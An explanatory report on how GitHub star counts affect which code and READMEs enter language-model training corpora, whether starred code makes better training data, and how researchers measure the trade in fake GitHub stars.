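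These pages show only that copies exist. A crawler may never visit them, and if it does, the filters for web text may discard them. The Stack removes near-duplicates only among its own files, so if copies survive in several sources, a model could see the same README more often than the mixture weight for code implies. Opting out of The Stack doesn't affect the copies on other websites.

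## Where do star counts decide what is kept?

The Stack v3 has no general star threshold, so the student's README could enter it without any stars. Star counts still affect which files the corpus includes. Developers of code corpora have used star counts to choose which repositories to download, which forks to skip and which of several similar files to keep. Some have also given the counts to the model itself or to other people who train on the data.

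### Thresholds for entry

The Pile, the public collection from 2020, included GitHub repositories only if they had more than 100 stars. Its developers used stars as a proxy for quality. They took the idea from WebText, a collection of web pages chosen based on the votes their links had received on Reddit.

The 100-star threshold was nearly the only quality control on The Pile's GitHub text. The developers also skipped repositories of 1 GB or more and files over 100 kB, because most files that large were repetitive program output or data, and they left further quality filtering for later. This gave them about 631 GiB of text, from which they took a random 95 GiB to keep the collection manageable. Star counts above 100 made no difference to this selection, so text from a repository with 101 stars had about the same 15% chance of being included as text from one with 100,000. The developers didn't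 remove near-duplicates from the GitHub text, so they didn't need a rule for choosing which copy to keep.

Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, list GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two openly available language models, among those trained on The Pile. They also trained their own coding model, PolyCoder, on repositories with at least 50 stars. In October 2021, they copied the most popular repositories in each of 12 programming languages, stopping at about 25,000 per language so that the most common languages would not dominate. This gave them 147,095 repositories, less than 0.1% of the number in The Stack v3's training set.

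Only Python and JavaScript reached the limit of 25,000 repositories. Since Xu and colleagues took the most popular repositories, the effective threshold for these two languages was probably higher than 50 stars. Fifty stars was enough for Java, which had 15,044 repositories, and Rust, which had 4,991. A Rust project with 55 stars could therefore have entered the corpus while a Python project with the same count was left out.

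A repository can also pass a star threshold and still have its README left out. PolyCoder's developers took only the files in each repository's main programming language. This excluded READMEs from even the most popular repositories, and any English the model learned came from comments in the code.

### The fork rule

For The Stack v3, Hugging Face downloaded forks only if they had at least five stars. GitHub counts a fork's stars separately from the original's, so a new fork starts at zero even when it copies a famous project. Many developers fork a repository only to make a small change, so the rule keeps the crawler from downloading many copies that deduplication would remove anyway.

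The star requirement for forks can also exclude original work. Suppose a developer forks an abandoned weather library, rewrites most of the code and gives it a new README. If the fork has four stars, none of this work enters v3. The same files would not have needed any stars in a new repository.

Forks that meet the condition still go through deduplication. Their unchanged files are exact duplicates of the original's, and the tie-break rule usually keeps the original's copy because the original has more stars. A fork with five stars therefore contributes mainly new files and files its owner has changed substantially. The dataset also labels each fork and lists its source repository, so users can exclude forks from training.

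### Choosing between copies

Tie-break rules apply to far more files than the fork rule does. When Huang and colleagues prepared data for their coding model OpenCoder, they kept one file from each group of identical GitHub files, choosing the one with the most stars and the latest commit. Nearly 75% of the files were exact duplicates. They then used MinHash to find near-duplicates and applied the same rule, which removed another 6% of the files.

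In their Python experiment, deduplication cut 485.8 million files to 30.5 million, or about one in 16, and those files held only 2.4% of the original tokens. This is a much steeper reduction than the overall figures of 75% and 6% suggest. Python code may be unusually repetitive, or the experiment may have grouped files differently.

Star counts helped to choose which file to keep from each group of copies, but they did not affect how many files remained. Any rule that kept one file per group would have left about 30.5 million. The figures do not show how often star counts decided the choice, since every copy in a group may come from a repository with no stars.

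Huang and colleagues also tried comparing whole repositories instead of single files. This reduced 11.0 million Python repositories to 7.5 million and left about three times as many tokens as comparing files did, but a model trained on them did worse on two sets of programming problems. They therefore kept the file-by-file method, under which a repository can lose some files and keep others.

For The Stack v3, Hugging Face keeps the file from the repository with the most stars. If the stars are equal, it prefers the repository with more forks, then a file with a permissive license, and finally the repository that was created first. The Stack v2 also put stars and forks first, but used the latest commit date to settle remaining ties. Its developers described this ranking as a way to preserve repository context. All files in a repository share the same star count, so ranking by stars tends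 to keep the files of a popular project together.

Because stars are compared before licenses, a copy with 40 stars and no license is kept over an original with 10 stars and an MIT license. The original has an advantage only if the stars, forks and license status are all equal. This may happen fairly often, because most repositories have few stars or none. Among copies with no stars or forks, the license and the age of the repository decide which one is kept.

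A file must also pass the license check to be considered. If the most popular copy is under the GPL, v3 excludes it and can keep a less popular copy without a detected license instead. This could happen when someone copies code from a GPL project but leaves out the license text.

### An example with three files

Suppose three repositories contain the same Java file, about 500 words long, except for one word in a comment. The comment explains that the program saves its results as one table for each city, region or month:

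- **City:** the repository has no stars.
- **Region:** the repository has 40 stars.
- **Month:** the repository has 300 stars.

All three repositories have the same permissive license. The table shows what each rule would do with the files if used alone, assuming the software recognises all three as near-duplicates.

| Rule | City (0 stars) | Region (40 stars) | Month (300 stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
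| The Pile: more than 100 stars | Excluded | Excluded | Eligible for the random sample |
| PolyCoder: at least 50 stars | Excluded | Excluded | Kept |
| The Stack v3's fork rule, if all three were forks | Excluded | Downloaded | Downloaded |
| Tie-break by stars, as in OpenCoder and The Stack v3 | Excluded | Excluded | Kept |

The two thresholds and the tie-break rule all keep the same file here. Without the 300-star repository, neither threshold would keep any of the files, but the tie-break rule would keep the "region" version. If the repository with the "region" version were also missing, the tie-break rule would keep the "city" version, even though it has no stars.

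Unlike a star threshold, a tie-break rule depends only on which near-duplicate file has more stars, so a lead of one star has the same effect as a lead of 260. A file with no near-duplicates stays in the corpus regardless of its star count, at least until the quality filters are applied.

### When does the choice change the text?

If the three Java files were identical, the model would train on the same text whichever copy the rule kept, but the choice could change what surrounds that text. In The Stack v3, the file would appear alongside the other files from the repository with 300 stars.

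When files are near-duplicates, the rule also determines which wording is kept. In the example, the model would learn that the program makes one table for each month, and its training data would not include "city" or "region" in this comment. If the files were READMEs with different claims about the same software, star counts would determine which claims stayed in the corpus.

How much the copies can differ depends on how similar two files must be to count as near-duplicates, and the two corpora differ widely on this. For OpenCoder, Huang and colleagues recorded 2,048 MinHash numbers per file and divided them into 16 groups of 128. Two files match if all the numbers in at least one group agree. For two files with Jaccard similarity *s*, the chance of this is:

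chance of a match = 1 − (1 − *s*¹²⁸)¹⁶

Changing one word in a 500-word file lowers its similarity to the original to 0.98, which gives a 72% chance of a match. Changing two words in different places lowers the similarity to 0.96 and the chance to 9%. At a similarity of 0.90, the chance is about 1 in 45,000. OpenCoder's tie-break rule therefore chooses almost entirely between identical or very nearly identical files. This may also be why the near-duplicate step removed only 6% of the files.

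The cut-off of 0.7 in The Stack v3 allows much larger differences. In a 500-word README, someone could rewrite about 80 words, enough for a whole paragraph on what the software does or how it compares with others, and still leave the similarity at 0.71. Both corpora keep the copy with the most stars, so stars can affect the wording far more in The Stack v3 than in OpenCoder.

This rule applies only to texts with near-duplicates. Most of a typical project's README may be original, in which case there is no other version to keep instead. The effect is greatest for text that people copy and adapt, such as templates, tutorials and the documentation of projects with many forks.

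### Star counts as metadata

A corpus can also include star counts as metadata, meaning information about a file rather than part of its text. StarCoder's developers showed the model star counts by adding a label before some of the code files. The label gave the repository's star count as one of five ranges: 0, 1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 and more than 1,000. They used ranges so that the model would not learn to depend on exact numbers. The three Java files would fall into the ranges 0, 10–100 and 100–1,000.

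The developers added the star-count label to a file with a probability of 20%, and decided separately whether to add the repository's name and the file name. Leaving the labels out most of the time taught the model to work without them. The star-count labels did not affect which files the developers kept, but the model could learn from them how code from popular repositories differs from other code, and perhaps imitate popular code when a prompt included a high star range. StarCoder2's training format left the star counts out.

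The Stack v3 includes each repository's exact star count as of the day of the crawl. Stars gained or lost later don't change the count in that release. Developers who train on the data can use the counts to set their own threshold, such as 10 or 100 stars, or to train more often on popular repositories. A model's training data can therefore have a star threshold even if the original corpus had none.

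Developers cannot recover the less popular copies from the ready-made training set, because the tie-break rule has already removed them. To make a different choice, they need the full corpus, in which Hugging Face keeps all the near-duplicates and labels each group. They could then keep the oldest copy of each file, for example, or choose one at random. The full corpus also lists every repository that contains a given file, so developers could measure popularity by how often people have copied the file instead of by stars. But the full corpus is far larger than the training set, and developers who use it have to do the filtering themselves, so many will probably use the ready-made set.

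### What do closed laboratories do?

Companies that keep their training data secret may use star counts in any of these ways, or not at all. OpenAI released some details about Codex, the model behind the first version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI collected Codex's training data in May 2020 from more than 54 million public repositories. Few repositories have even 10 stars, so a collection this large is very unlikely to have started with a high star threshold.

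The filters OpenAI disclosed for Codex removed files that were too large, had very long lines, contained few letters and digits, or appeared to be machine-generated. None of them used star counts. OpenAI also described the files as "unique", but Xu and colleagues could not tell exactly how it had removed duplicates. If it removed only exact duplicates, the text would have been the same whichever copy it kept.

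Codex is an early model, so these details may reveal little about how companies prepare their data now. Hugging Face noted in 2026 that the data behind most coding models never becomes public, so outsiders can't tell whether star counts affected which repositories a typical commercial model learned from. But a company that trains on The Stack v3's ready-made training set adopts its tie-break rule, even if the company's engineers never look at a star count.

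## Do stars pick out better training data?

A star threshold makes sense only if popular repositories hold better training text than the rest. Many researchers assume that they do. *Adoption and Evolution of Code Style and Best Programming Practices* (2026), a study of 1,036 Java repositories, calls stars the best proxy for popularity and consequently for quality. Two teams tested this by training language models with and without a threshold of five stars, and both times the model trained on the more popular repositories wrote worse code.

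### The SantaCoder experiment

BigCode ran the first test while preparing SantaCoder, a small coding model that came before StarCoder. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes ablations, experiments that change one choice and compare the resulting models. Each model had 1.1 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and trained on 118 billion tokens. The baseline model used 268 GB of Java, JavaScript and Python files from The Stack v1.1. For another model, the team kept only files from repositories with at least five stars, reasoning that a lower count would not indicate popularity.

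This threshold removed 69% of the data by volume, leaving 83 GB. More than 40% of the files had no stars, and a threshold of 10 would have removed only another 5%. The remaining 31% is a large share, given how few repositories have even 10 stars. Popular repositories probably hold more code each, and they may be more likely to have the permissive license that v1 required.

The team tested the models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, and on versions of both translated into Java and JavaScript. Each problem describes a function for the model to write, and hidden tests check whether the function works.

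The main measure is pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a problem is correct. The team generated 200 answers to each problem and calculated how likely a random 100 of them would be to include a correct one:

pass@100 = 1 − (ways to choose 100 wrong answers ÷ ways to choose any 100 of the 200 answers)

If one of the 200 answers is correct, it has an even chance of being among the 100, so the problem scores 0.50. Two correct answers give about 0.75, even though the other 198 are wrong, and none gives 0. The model's result is the average over all problems. Pass@100 is therefore generous. It measures whether a model can solve a problem at all, whereas pass@1, the chance that a single attempt works, is closer to ordinary use.

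In the fill-in-the-middle test, the team hid one line of a working function and counted how often the model reproduced that line exactly. Each cell in the table gives the baseline's score followed by the score with the star threshold.

| Language | HumanEval, pass@100 | MBPP, pass@100 | Fill-in-the-middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.64 → 0.54 |
| JavaScript | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.64 → 0.59 | 0.61 → 0.57 |
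| Python | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.42 → 0.37 |

Every score fell. Pass@100 fell by 3 to 5 percentage points in the table, but by 3 to 6 in the paper's text. Fill-in-the-middle scores fell by 4 to 10 points in the table and 5 to 11 in the text. The table's scores have only two decimals, so rounding is enough to explain both discrepancies. Pass@1 fell in all six comparisons. On the JavaScript version of MBPP, it fell from 0.25 to 0.19, a loss of about a quarter.

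Some of these differences are small enough to be partly chance, since the team reports only one model for each filter. Another filter removed only about 5% of the data, yet it raised the fill-in-the-middle scores by 3 or 4 points. The 4-point drop for JavaScript would therefore be weak evidence on its own. On pass@100, however, that filter changed the scores by no more than 2 points, while the star threshold lowered all six by at least 3.

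A change in the mix of languages doesn't explain the result either. JavaScript lost the most data, so Python's share of the training set rose from 28% to 32%. The model was trained on more Python than the baseline was, and it still wrote worse Python.

### Did the model see too little data too often?

Both models trained on 118 billion tokens, but the star threshold left one of them with less than a third as much text, so it repeated that text more often. A model may learn less from a file it has already seen. This could explain why the threshold did harm even if the code it kept was better.

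A rough estimate shows how much repetition there was. The training set of The Stack v3 has about 3.2 bytes per token. If the same ratio applied here, the two models' data would work out as follows:

| | Baseline | At least five stars |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 268 GB | 83 GB |
| Estimated tokens | 83 billion | 26 billion |
| Epochs in 118 billion tokens | 1.4 | 4.6 |

At 4 bytes per token, the figures would be 1.8 and 5.7 epochs. Either way, the model with the threshold was trained on each of its files about 3.2 times as often as the baseline was on its files. That is a real difference, although StarCoderBase was later trained on its data for four or five epochs.

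Ben Allal and colleagues reply that the gap on HumanEval opened early in training. By the estimate above, the model with the threshold began its second pass after about 26 billion tokens, or 22% of the way through. A gap that opened before then can't come from repetition, because both models had read the same amount of fresh text. The team shows the gap in a chart but doesn't say exactly when it began. They conclude that data size is not the only cause. Repetition could still have widened the gap later.

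The team did not train a third model on a random 83 GB of the baseline's files, which would have been a better control. That model would have repeated its data as often as the starred-code model did, so any remaining difference between the two would have come from the choice of repositories. The early gap is still decent evidence against the idea that starred code is better for training, since better code should have given the starred-code model an advantage in its first pass, before repetition began.

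### OpenCoder and the loss of variety

Huang and colleagues repeated the test while developing OpenCoder. They trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters, one on their original code data and one on files from repositories with at least five stars. The model trained on the original data again did better on coding benchmarks. They report the results only in charts. They also don't give the size of the filtered set, so the objection about repetition applies here too.

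The model with the star threshold had a lower training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in its training text, even though it was worse at solving problems. Each model's loss came from its own training data, and data is easier to predict when the files are more uniform or the model has read them several times. A low loss on such data doesn't show that the model has learned more about programming.

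Huang and colleagues suggest that the starred files were better on average but less varied. To examine variety, they represented each file's content as a set of numbers and plotted the files as points, with similar files close together. The star threshold clearly changed the spread of the points. They also report a good deal of well-structured, algorithm-rich code in the "filtered data", which apparently means the files the threshold removed.

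This explanation is plausible, but Huang and colleagues call it an assumption, and they didn't test it by restoring the variety while keeping the popularity. It does fit the earlier finding that selecting repositories by stars has high precision and low recall. A software researcher who needs a thousand sound projects can accept low recall, but in a language model's training data it means losing most of the sound code on GitHub, including code for unusual purposes that few people have reason to star.

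Newer work gives the idea some indirect support, though it tested other filters and not stars. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, found that a popular quality filter for web pages removed too much code-related material. Models trained on the filtered pages did worse on code than models trained on pages chosen for variety.

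A possible counterexample is *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens. It reports that adding a set of rules to the corpus's code filters led to models that predicted code better and improved on other tests. One of the rules dropped repositories with few or no stars. The set also dropped files with too few or too many comments and HTML files with little code relative to text. Because the paper reports the effect only for the whole set, the star rule may have helped, done nothing or done slight harm that the other rules made up for.

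### What did the experiments leave untested?

Both experiments used a threshold of five stars. In SantaCoder's data, a threshold of 10 would have kept nearly the same files, so the result would probably have been similar. Neither experiment tested the Pile's much higher threshold of more than 100 stars, or gentler uses of stars, such as keeping every file but training more often on popular repositories. The results also don't apply to tie-break rules, which remove very little variety from the corpus.

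The models were small even for their time, and coding models have since become much larger and train on trillions of tokens. A larger model might learn more from the rare code that a star threshold removes, or it might train on so much other code that the removal makes little difference. It is hard to know which without a test at that scale.

The benchmarks are also narrow, and mostly test short, self-contained functions. Popular repositories could still be better examples of how to organise a large project or maintain it over many years, and neither experiment would have detected that.

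There is even less evidence for READMEs. SantaCoder's training data contained only Java, JavaScript and Python files, so it included no Markdown READMEs. The star threshold did seem to help slightly in one test that involved prose, in which the models wrote docstrings for Python functions. The team compared these with the original docstrings using BLEU, a score for overlapping words and phrases. The model with the threshold scored 18.04 and the baseline 17.67. Ben Allal and colleagues link the better scores to a larger share of Python in the training data. BLEU measures how closely a docstring resembles the original, not whether either one is true.

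A popular project's README may be more accurate than an obscure one's because more readers can notice mistakes, or it may just be better advertising. The ablations don't support either possibility, because neither team tested factual claims in prose.

### Scoring the files themselves

Developers now often filter code for quality by having a language model judge each file's text. In an early example, *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) used GPT-4 to rate about 100,000 code samples by their educational value for a beginner, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings for the rest of a collection of more than 35 million.

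*Seed-Coder* (2025), a report from the technology company ByteDance, describes the method in more detail. ByteDance took a random sample of 222,066 files and had the language model DeepSeek-V2-Chat give each one a score from 0 to 10. The instructions asked about four qualities:

- **Readability:** sensible names, consistent formatting and a reasonable number of comments.
- **Modularity:** separate parts that each do one clear job.
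- **Clarity:** little repetition or leftover debugging code.
- **Reusability:** complete, working functions that other projects could easily use.

Files that were mostly settings or data, or that were generated by a program, were supposed to get a zero. ByteDance then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict these scores, since running the larger model on every file would have cost far too much. On 1,178 test files, the small model's predictions were off by an average of 0.91 points, and it had trouble identifying files that deserved a zero. ByteDance used it to discard roughly the lowest-scoring 10% of files, which left about a trillion tokens.

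A filter like this can keep a good file from a repository with no stars and drop a bad one from a famous project, while a star threshold treats every file in a repository alike. ByteDance also removed far less than the 69% removed by SantaCoder's threshold, partly to preserve variety. It offers benchmark charts as evidence that the scoring helps, but did not compare the scorer with a star threshold.

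Learned scores have become more common since then. For *SmolLM2* (2025), a family of small language models, Hugging Face used classifiers to cut about 450 billion tokens of code to the 125 billion it considered educational and well documented. *IMU-1* (2026) applies the same kind of classifier to Python files and requires a higher score late in training. In *State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), the software company Infosys reports examining more than 50 possible signs of quality, including those from the SantaCoder experiments. It settled on statistics about the text, measures of commenting and scores from models, and its list does not include stars.

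In their 2026 pipeline, Tu and colleagues keep a file only if it passes three model-based checks. For each programming language, a language model labels 50,000 files by their main role, such as testing, configuration or implementing an algorithm, and a classifier learns from these labels to assign roles. A second classifier estimates whether a file contains problem-solving logic, and a third model scores its quality using ByteDance's instructions. Few files pass all three, yet the team's models improved, so a strict filter doesn't always hurt. The kind of files a filter keeps seems to matter more than how many it removes. The pipeline still uses stars, but only to rank near-duplicates.

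None of these scorers checks whether a README is truthful. ByteDance's sample included 8,845 Markdown files, which the language model scored using instructions written for code. Read literally, those instructions would give a zero to a README that is all prose, since it contains no program logic, but ByteDance still lists Markdown among the formats in its training data. When the company scored web pages in a similar way, documentation sites consistently scored well because of their tidy formatting, while forums scored lower despite their valuable content. ByteDance treated this as a bias and tried to correct it.

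ByteDance also kept a star threshold in one part of its data. To teach its models how programmers change code, it collected 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories, each with at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of activity. Each commit is paired with the repository's README, and the model is trained to predict the change. The repositories average about 530 commits each, so a single README could appear in the training data many times, although ByteDance later removed some of the repetition.

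## How large is the trade in fake stars, and how is it measured?

Star counts affect which repositories some code corpora include, and anyone can buy stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) estimates that repositories received about six million fake stars between July 2019 and December 2024. The team used StarScout, a program that searches public records of GitHub activity for accounts that star repositories in suspicious ways. The stars are only suspected fakes because outsiders can't see payments.

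Most of the team worked at Carnegie Mellon University. They presented the final version of the paper at a software engineering conference in April 2026. One author worked for Socket, a security company that uses the detector to warn customers about suspicious software.

### Who buys stars?

Start-ups buy stars because some investors treat the star count as a sign that a product is viable, and large companies occasionally do the same. Some software developers buy them to make their GitHub profiles more impressive when they apply for jobs. Criminals use fake stars to make repositories that contain malware look trustworthy. He and colleagues take most of these motives from news reports, blog posts and online discussions, which don't show how common each one is.

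Sellers usually offer stars in batches of 50 or 100, on their own websites, in messaging apps or on shopping sites. Developers also star one another's repositories through exchanges, and some companies give gifts to people who star theirs. One database company did this, and its technology chief later apologised. Hao He and colleagues count all of these stars as fake because they don't reflect genuine interest in the software.

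In July 2024, the team listed seven sellers they had found through Google. Prices ranged from $0.10 to $1.62 per star, although the upper end is $2.00 in the paper's text. Most sellers promised delivery within a week, and some within hours.

He and colleagues knew of only one earlier academic study of this market. Its researchers used bait repositories to collect 1,023 accounts that gave stars for sellers, then trained a classifier that found another 63,872 suspected accounts from 2015 to 2019. They described the accounts but not the repositories that received the stars.

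### How does StarScout find suspicious stars?

StarScout uses GH Archive, the public activity log that Hugging Face also drew on for its crawl list. For every star, the log records the account, the repository and the time. He and colleagues studied a period with 326 million stars and billions of other events. GH Archive doesn't store files, so StarScout analyzes only account behavior, not the code or the README.

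One of StarScout's signals, low activity, flags a star if the account that gave it has no other stars on record and at most one other event, which must involve the same repository on the same day. A real person could easily leave the same record by opening an account, starring a friend's project and never returning. StarScout therefore counts these stars only if the repository has at least 50 suspected fakes, because sellers often require a minimum order of that size. This signal accounts for 1.06 million of the suspected fake stars.

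Other sellers use the same accounts for many customers. Since they promise quick delivery, their accounts tend to star the same repositories at about the same time. StarScout's lockstep signal looks for a group of at least 50 accounts and at least 10 repositories that meets this condition:

for every repository: stars from the group within some 30-day period ≥ 25

The threshold of 25 is half the minimum group size, and it stays the same for larger groups. The 30-day period can differ between repositories.

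To illustrate the rule on a smaller scale, suppose it required only four accounts and three repositories, so that each repository needed two stars from the group within 30 days. The table gives the date each account starred each repository.

| Account | Weather library | Photo editor | Chat program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 March | 10 April | 2 May |
| B | 5 March | – | 4 May |
| C | – | 12 April | 3 May |
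| D | 4 March | 15 June | – |

The weather library and the chat program each received three stars within three days. The photo editor received two stars in April, which is enough even though D's star came two months later. All three repositories meet the condition, so StarScout would flag the group even though only A starred all of them. If C had starred the photo editor in August instead, no 30-day period would include two of its stars. Only two repositories would then meet the condition, so StarScout would not flag the group.

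StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook has used to detect fake likes, because checking every possible combination of accounts and repositories would take far too long. CopyCatch starts from one repository and repeatedly adjusts the time period and the group to find as many accounts and repositories as it can that fit the pattern. This is fast, but it can miss some groups. The team split the data into overlapping six-month periods to avoid missing groups whose activity crossed a boundary. The lockstep signal identified 4.93 million suspected fake stars.

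### Which repositories probably sought fake stars?

A repository can receive fake stars without its owner's involvement. He, Yang and colleagues think that some controlled accounts also star famous projects to look like ordinary users. The first version of their paper, *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024), gives the example of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. StarScout flagged 1,143 of its roughly 97,000 stars, or about 1.2%, and the flagged stars were scattered over time.

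StarScout therefore applies a filter to find repositories that probably ran a campaign, meaning that they gained a noticeable part of their star count from a burst of fake stars. A repository must meet two conditions:

- In at least one month, it received more than 50 suspected fake stars, and these made up more than half of its new stars.
- Suspected fakes make up more than 10% of all the stars it has ever received.

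Suppose a repository gains 120 stars in May, and StarScout flags 80 of them. If the repository has 300 stars in total, the 80 are 27% of them, and StarScout keeps it. If it has 5,000 stars, the 80 are 1.6%, and StarScout drops it. The filter protects popular projects from false accusations, but it also misses a popular project that did buy 80 stars.

The filter reduced the number of repositories from 26,254 to 18,617. The team links the campaigns in the remaining repositories to 3.81 million fake stars and about 301,000 accounts. The six million in the paper's title is the count before filtering. The other 2.2 million stars may also be fake, but there is less reason to think that the repositories' owners wanted them.

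### Why did the first version say 4.5 million?

The first version used data up to October 2024, and the team later extended it to December. The two papers give these totals:

| | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fake stars before filtering | 4.53 million | 6.0 million |
| Fake stars after filtering | 3.1 million | 3.81 million |
| Repositories with campaigns | 15,835 | 18,617 |
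| Accounts in campaigns | 278,000 | 301,000 |

The detection rules hardly changed. The first paper describes the lockstep period as 15 days on either side of a central date, and the final paper describes it as 30 days from a starting date, which is the same length. Almost all of the increase came from the lockstep signal, which rose from 3.58 million stars to 4.93 million.

New activity in the last months of 2024 explains only part of the increase. The first version reported campaigns in 3,216 repositories for July 2024, and the final version reported 3,499 for the same month. StarScout probably caught some of the additional repositories when it searched July again as part of a later six-month period. CopyCatch can miss groups, so a second search can find accounts and repositories that the first missed.

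### How reliable are the results?

Hao He and colleagues tested StarScout on a malware operation that the security company Check Point had documented in 2024. The data included 847 repositories with more than 50 stars each from 15,672 highly suspicious accounts. StarScout found 688 of the repositories (81%) and 11,903 of the accounts (76%). Buying stars to see whether StarScout caught them would have been the most direct test, but the researchers decided against it because they would have been paying the sellers and creating spam for other developers.

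StarScout therefore missed about a fifth of the repositories in a large operation that seems well suited to its method. It may well miss a larger share of the stars that start-ups buy in small numbers, because it ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fakes. The team based that threshold on sellers' minimum orders, but the dataset was too large for them to test many alternatives. Stars that real people give in return for gifts are also hard to detect if those people otherwise use GitHub normally.

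It is harder to tell how many of the flagged repositories are false positives. He et al. checked how many flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, since GitHub removes fraudulent and malicious ones. For comparison, they checked a random sample of 10,000 repositories with at least 50 stars and 10,000 accounts that had starred them.

| | Repositories no longer on GitHub | Accounts no longer on GitHub |
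|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Flagged by StarScout, before filtering | 70.1% | 18.8% |
| In campaigns, after filtering | 90.4% | 57.1% |

These large differences suggest that the filter is useful. Among repositories flagged by the low-activity signal, it raised the share that had disappeared from 14% to 79%. But a deletion doesn't prove that someone bought stars. GitHub could have removed a repository for malware or copyright infringement, or the owner could have deleted it. The check also doesn't support the accusations against the 1,783 campaign repositories that were still online, which are the ones a later crawl could have copied.

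The accounts' other activity provides some further evidence. About 78% of the accounts in campaigns belonged to a cluster that did almost nothing but give stars. Another 7% mostly starred and forked repositories, and the team believes some of these belong to sellers who offer both. The remaining 15% looked more realistic, with uploads and repositories of their own. The team examined some of these by hand and could not always tell whether a real person was behind the account.

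Honest behaviour can also match StarScout's rules. The first version mentions a tutorial that asks readers to star its repository. If many beginners opened accounts to follow the tutorial and then stopped using GitHub, their stars would fit the low-activity signal. A class of 60 students who starred one another's ten team projects could trigger the lockstep signal and pass the filter.

He and colleagues note that even if StarScout were 99% precise, it would wrongly accuse about 180 repositories. The first version used 90%, which gave roughly 1,500. Both percentages are hypothetical. They say StarScout's evidence isn't enough to justify punishing an account or repository, and that GitHub has private information, such as IP addresses, that could help confirm a case.

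### How large is the trade?

Fake stars are a small share of all the stars on GitHub. The team puts them at no more than 1% in any month, though the paper's totals give a slightly higher figure of 1.2% (3.81 million of 326 million). The sums of money also seem modest. At the prices the team found, 3.81 million stars would have cost between about $380,000 and $6.2 million over five and a half years. The actual amount could be lower, because people who control their own accounts or exchange stars don't pay a seller, or higher, because StarScout misses some purchases.

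The effect on newly popular repositories is much larger. In July 2024, the worst month, 16.7% of repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake star campaign. Most repositories never gain 50 stars in a month, so a few thousand with bought stars can make up a large share of those that do.

Hao He and colleagues found at most 10 repositories with fake-star campaigns in most months before 2022, around a dozen in 2022 and 2023, and thousands in 2024. The published figures end in December 2024, seven months before Hugging Face finished its crawl for The Stack v3, so they don't show whether the trade has continued to grow.

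The final version found that only 78 of the repositories had appeared on GitHub Trending, a page that lists currently popular repositories, although the archive the team used covered just five programming languages. Package registries contained 738 packages linked to 229 of the repositories, and about 70% of these packages had no other package in the registry that depended on them.

### How much of it is malware?

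Hao He and colleagues conclude that most fake stars promote short-lived phishing repositories, which trick people into downloading malware. In one example, the README described a blockchain application, but the code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. The repository had 111 stars, and StarScout flagged at least 109 of them.

The team could not inspect most of the repositories, because 16,834 of the 18,617 had already disappeared and GH Archive does not keep their files. When the team worked on the first version, other archives, including Software Heritage, had the contents of less than 1% of the deleted repositories. The team therefore relied mainly on the repositories' names. Common words such as "crack", "bot" and "cheat" suggest pirated software, cryptocurrency trading programs and tools for cheating in games. Surviving repositories with similar names often contained spam or malware,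 so the team infers that many of the deleted ones did too.

This inference is plausible, but the names alone don't establish a majority. The words in the team's table occur 7,770 times, so they can appear in the names of at most 46% of the deleted repositories. Some of them, such as "free", "pro" and "studio", are also common in the names of legitimate software. Less common words may point to malware in many of the other repositories, but the paper gives no counts for those words. The team's explanation also fits the fact that 84% of all repositories with campaigns were active for less than ten days.

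The team used READMEs to sort three groups of surviving repositories into categories: all 78 that had appeared on GitHub Trending, the 229 linked to packages, and a random sample of 299 others. The table gives the most common categories in two of these groups.

| Category | Random sample | GitHub Trending |
|---|---|---|
| Spam or phishing | 31.1% | 20.5% |
| Tutorials and demonstrations | 20.4% | 5.1% |
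| AI and language models | 15.1% | 32.1% |
| Tools and applications | 13.0% | 19.2% |
| Blockchain | 10.0% | 12.8% |

More than two thirds of the random sample therefore did not look like spam or phishing. The AI category included many start-up products and repositories for academic papers. Some owners in these categories may have bought stars for promotion, though the sample probably also includes false positives.

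The sorting is also uncertain. The team compared a person's decisions with those of a language model, o3-mini, and used the model's answers to correct human errors. The two agreed fairly well, but the model sometimes missed phishing repositories whose READMEs looked legitimate. Some repositories also changed over time. One looked like a machine-learning project until its owner added a link to malware six months after creating the repository. Others that seemed harmless when the team examined them could have changed later in the same way.

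### Do fake stars attract real ones?

Owners who buy stars for promotion hope that a higher count will bring real users. Hao He and colleagues tested this with panel autoregression, a statistical method that relates each month's results for many repositories to those of earlier months. They estimated how a repository's number of real stars (those StarScout had not flagged) changed after it gained real or fake ones. Their preferred model also accounts for lasting differences between repositories.

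| A 1% increase in... | Change in real stars if the earlier stars were real | Change in real stars if the earlier stars were fake |
|---|---|---|
| stars gained one month earlier | +0.364% | +0.074% |
| stars gained two months earlier | +0.148% | +0.029% |
| total stars gained before then | +0.097% | −0.045% |

By these estimates, when a repository doubles the fake stars it gains in one month, it tends to gain about 5% more real stars the next month. Doubling its real stars instead is associated with a 29% increase. After two months the association for fake stars turns negative, and doubling the total number of older fake stars is associated with about 3% fewer new real ones.

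He and colleagues describe the benefit as lasting less than two months, but the exact duration is uncertain. They also ran models with other lookback periods, from one month to six. Nearly all showed a gain in the first month and an eventual loss, but the gain ended at different times. One model still showed a benefit in the third month, while those with lookback periods of four months or more showed no clear benefit after the first.

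The results also don't prove that fake stars cause the later loss, because an inexperienced owner may be both more likely to buy stars and worse at keeping users interested. The team suggests that people may lose interest when a repository has many stars but little other activity.

A short-lived effect could still be enough for some buyers. A start-up may only need a high count on the day an investor looks at its repository, and a malware repository may disappear within days. The team's advice against buying stars applies mainly to owners who want to build a lasting group of users, and buying stars would also break GitHub's rules.

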